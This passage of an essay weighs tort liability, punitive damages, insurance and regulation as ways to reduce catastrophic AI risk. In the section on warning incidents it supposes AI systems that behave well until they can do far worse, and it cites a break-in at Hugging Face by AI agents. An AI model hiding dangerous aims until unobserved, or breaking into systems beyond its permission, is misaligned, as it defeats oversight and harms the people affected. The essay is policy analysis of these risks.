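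Weil accepts that American courts are unlikely to adopt this rule by themselves, because of the requirement of malice or recklessness. He would prefer legislatures to announce it in advance. An abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) also mentions paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall for plaintiffs.

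### Whether courts could put a number on the risk

To use the formula, a court would have to estimate N for an event that has never happened. If the chance of catastrophe was one in 5,000 instead of one in 500, the developer in the example should pay $200 million instead of $2 billion. AI experts disagree about this chance by much more than a factor of ten. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to be improvised and erratic, and doubts that such awards would make developers more careful. Developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

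Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is, including a regulator's decision about which precautions are worth their cost. A jury would at least know how the system had failed. Researchers could test whether a model is capable of each of several routes to catastrophe and, if so, how likely it is to take that route. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum for N, since the tests would miss some routes. The jury would then have to judge what the developer should have believed when it released the model, without assuming that the developer could have foreseen the accident.

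Weil's point that awards that are too high offset those that are too low is less reassuring when the developer cannot pay the largest ones. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, juries are equally likely to award nothing or $4 billion, and the developer has $3 billion. The average award is $2 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1.5 billion, because it cannot fully pay the high award that would offset the award of nothing.

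CT raises a similar difficulty. Weil defines it as expected harm but thinks a court could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the drug-trial system would injure anyone. If the court divides the $2 billion among the people actually injured, the developer expects to pay a tenth of that, or $200 million. To make the developer expect to pay the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion, twice the largest policy Weil knew of.

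### Catastrophes without useful warnings

A developer could respond to the threat of punitive damages by preventing small incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The formula partly guards against this. If the developer prevents half the injuries in the original drug trial without making a catastrophe less likely, it saves $5 million in compensation but still owes $2 billion in punitive damages, which the court divides among 50 plaintiffs instead of 100. If it prevents all the injuries, however, it owes nothing. The formula therefore gives the developer a very large incentive to prevent all the warning incidents, even if the catastrophic risk stays the same.

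Weil acknowledges this danger but sees no strong reason to think it likely. Anthropic's experiments with training Claude on cases like its own tests are some reason to worry, because a developer could similarly remove the kind of failure that leads to lawsuits and leave others in place.

Some catastrophes might also arrive without any warning incident, because a capable system could behave well until it had a chance to do something much worse. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 warning incidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With policies of $10 billion, that limit is $10 trillion, but it falls to $100 billion if there are only ten warnings for each catastrophe, which is far less than the cost of the pandemic.

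Weil replies that the incidents don't have to happen, because a developer that expects them will take precautions. He also thinks many dangerous systems would reveal themselves, either because they pursue a narrow goal regardless of whether they are caught, or because they attempt something ambitious and fail. The break-in at Hugging Face supports him to some extent, since OpenAI's agents did limited damage by methods that could have done much more. But we can't infer from such incidents how often a more capable system would reveal itself. If warnings turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must.

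Liability also does not cover harm that developers cause by rushing one another. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds by releasing a system too early. If that system injures someone, no court would hold Meta liable, although its decision to publish contributed to the injury. Weil concedes this and suggests regulating open releases directly. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and that governments using AI are often immune from lawsuits and respond more to politics than to money.

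### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers could charge careful AI developers less, as some did for anaesthetists who used the new monitors. They can also inspect a company, or withhold payment if it broke the terms of its policy. Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI risks, argues that insurers can also invest in safety when nobody else will. Suppose fireproofing a house costs $1,000 and reduces expected fire damage by $600 for the owner and $600 for the neighbours. The owner will not pay for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves $1,200. AI developers have the same problem with safety research, because each pays for its own while its competitors share the benefit.

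Trout's historical examples are encouraging. American insurers paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags. After states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways in those years, so insurers probably caused only part of the decline.

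Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent. In 2002, American states began to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. Customers sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the market grow, believing that insurers would learn which precautions worked and reward companies for taking them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why this largely failed.

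Cyber insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most kinds of attack and attackers kept changing their methods. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. They also could not easily tell how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. They therefore based premiums mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.

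As in the last row of the hospital table, the insurer cannot see the precaution and so does not reward it. Some insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how lawyers provided by insurers to oversee an investigation sometimes prevented anyone from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue.

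They expect AI insurance to follow the same pattern, except for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim's insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once.

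Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and commonly require precautions such as a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits them with making that precaution standard. Trout adds that even a premium based on a company's size discourages excessive dangerous activity, because the premium rises as the company grows. This is a good argument that crude premiums limit the amount of activity, but Trout thereby concedes that they do little to make companies more careful. Insurers also took most of twenty years to improve, and AI models change much faster than office networks.

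### What AI insurance covers

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI risks into those that policies cover explicitly, those that insurers may have to cover because an older policy doesn't mention AI, and those that policies exclude. By early 2026 insurers were trying to shrink the second group. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, had prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January. That month, Trout wrote that some major insurers were starting to exclude AI risks as their losses grew.

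Specialist insurers and start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, were competing to fill the gap. Their natural customers are businesses that sell AI products to nervous clients, who are reassured by proof of insurance. Such a policy might cover refunds that an AI customer-service agent wrongly promises. Insuring a developer against a catastrophe would mean covering far larger losses.

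The largest developers could not buy as much insurance as they wanted. Trout reported that insurers were reluctant to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern much smaller harms than those experts fear most. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

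Trout expects big developers to insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive can help a company set money aside, but the money was already the company's, so victims gain little. A captive is also too dependent on its parent to refuse cover for a risky release.

He would prefer developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its policyholders own. Each developer would then pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to watch them. If developers refused, the government could require them to carry catastrophe insurance and make insurers provide it jointly. A mutual would know more about AI than an ordinary insurer does, but its members might agree to be lenient with one another.

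### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when utilities would not build nuclear plants without insurance and insurers would not cover a large accident. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the present system as three layers. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the country's plant operators jointly pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. In practice, the Act leaves it to Congress to decide how to compensate victims beyond the cap.

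The middle layer makes each operator pay for accidents at other companies' plants, so operators have worked to make one another's plants safer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that when one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the removal of the utility's two top executives.

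Nuclear insurers also set prices with very little data. By the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. Trout says the insurers were right to within a factor of about ten. This is his best answer to the claim that nobody can insure a new technology without a history of accidents. But engineers could work out from a reactor's design how it might fail, and nobody can yet do that for a large AI model.

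Trout recommends a version of this system for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, and would have to carry insurance up to that cap. Nobody else would be liable, so insurers would know whose risk they were covering. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

Weil objects that a liability cap makes the public bear the worst risks, the ones developers most need to consider. He thinks Price-Anderson makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters. Regulators knew how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas no set of rules would make an arbitrarily powerful AI system safe.

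Trout replies that a company's liability is already limited to what it owns, so a cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, makes the company pay for more of the risk. Suppose a developer with $50 billion trains a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. The developer expects to lose $50 million if it has no insurance, and would pay a premium of about $200 million for cover up to a cap of $200 billion. The cap is an improvement, but it leaves $800 million of the expected harm uninsured. The cap is also twenty times the size of the largest policies Weil knew of, so insurers could not offer the cover without help.

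### The state as insurer of last resort

To deal with the remaining $800 million, Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to pay a fee in advance, based on the risk. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee doesn't depend on a warning incident. An optimistic executive would also find a definite fee now harder to ignore than a possible bill later. The government could not compensate anyone for human extinction, but the fee could still discourage developers from risking it.

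The government would need to know the risk. The fees that nuclear operators used to pay for a similar guarantee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not reduce them. Trout would instead survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If the group predicted that 10% of experts would put the chance of some disaster above one in 1,000, and 30% did, those 30% earn a bonus.

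In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do the same. Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. But the method rewards honesty and effort rather than accuracy, so if the experts all share a mistaken belief, they will report it.

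The plan may also repeat the fault Trout finds in the nuclear fees. He recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, and his sample survey question is about how likely an AI trained with a given amount is to cause a disaster. Unless the survey also covers each developer's precautions, a careful developer will pay as much as a careless one that uses the same amount of computing power.

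Some of the money would go back into safety research, through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. The government would add up the square roots of the contributions and square the result to get the project's total funding. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This encourages developers to support research they all need, though they could cheat by secretly agreeing to back each other's projects.

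### Liability compared with regulation

A government that can estimate the risk well enough to set a fee might instead regulate what developers do. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. The table applies them to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and to a model that causes a catastrophe.

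| | Favours liability if | Bad medical advice | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the regulator | It usually does | It does, but may still know too little |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for the harm | It usually can | It cannot |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims can identify the company and sue | Many will not realise that the advice was bad | Evidence, victims or courts may not survive |
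| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so there are few cases to decide | Many small cases are expensive | Supervising a few developers is cheap beside the harm |

For catastrophes, knowledge is the only factor that clearly favours liability over regulation. For bad advice, the company's ability to pay also favours liability, but many victims never sue, which is a reason to have some regulation as well. Shavell concluded that society should control serious hazards to health and the environment directly and leave the typical private accident mainly to the courts.

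Governments can also combine liability and regulation, which Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds is generally better than using either alone. Suppose a law requires every hospital to buy the $40,000 monitoring, including those too poor to buy it voluntarily. The regulator doesn't know that in some hospitals a second device, costing $10,000, would cut the remaining chance of an accident from 0.4% to 0.2%. A hospital that can pay for its accidents would save $20,000 in expected liability by installing the device, so it will install it voluntarily. A hospital with $3 million would save only $6,000, so it won't install the device, but the law will still have made it buy the monitoring.

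### Whether tort law should be central

Two Lawfare articles in 2024 took opposite positions on how much AI governance should rely on lawsuits. One of them, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, treats tort law as a way to fill gaps, valuable because it already applies to developers, adapts to new situations, and is harder for an industry to capture than a single agency. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, because lawsuits cannot deter harms that exceed what a company owns and courts may take years or decades to settle the rules. Elsewhere, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, while noting that tort law governs the field largely because regulation is so sparse.

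They also worry that liability favours the wrong companies. If the threat of lawsuits makes developers cautious in proportion to the danger they see, those that underestimate it will release the most. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion and has an expected liability of $2 billion. A developer that estimates the liability correctly will withhold the model, but one that estimates it at $500 million will release it. A regulation that requires every developer to run the same tests does not depend on how dangerous each one believes its model to be.

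Weil would make liability the centre of AI policy and use regulation to fill its gaps. In his view, the basic problem is that developers profit from AI while other people bear much of the risk, and liability addresses this directly. Liability also gives companies a reason to look for better precautions than regulators know how to require. He would make insurance compulsory so that overconfident developers would have to convince an insurer to cover them, and an insurer's business depends on avoiding unprofitable risks.

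This argument requires strict liability, because negligence law rewards developers only for precautions that a court would demand. Critics worry about the cost of strict liability. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance, so they would pay twice for cover if developers insured the same injuries and added the premiums to their prices. Strict liability could then leave people worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer. This objection is serious for ordinary injuries but has little force for catastrophes that no health insurer could pay for either.

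The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that compulsory insurance might help, and Weil wants a regulator to decide how much of it each model needs. He calls this a hybrid, but it is close to a licensing system in which an insurer ultimately decides whether a developer can release a model.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether insurers would make that decision better than an agency. Weil's main argument against regulators is that they know less than developers, but so do insurers. Cyber insurers, for example, spent years setting premiums without finding out how secure their customers were. Unlike an agency, an insurer has its own money at stake, but its loss is limited to the size of the policy. Like a developer that cannot pay for all the harm it causes, it therefore has no financial reason to distinguish a $10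 billion disaster from a $10 trillion one.

Insurers and agencies would both do better with more information, and Schwarcz and Wolff would start there. The United States waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring companies in critical industries to report cyberattacks, twenty years after California's first law on stolen data. California's 2025 law on reporting AI incidents is a weak deterrent because it caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But the incident reports and descriptions of safeguards it requires could still help insurers set premiums and regulators write rules.
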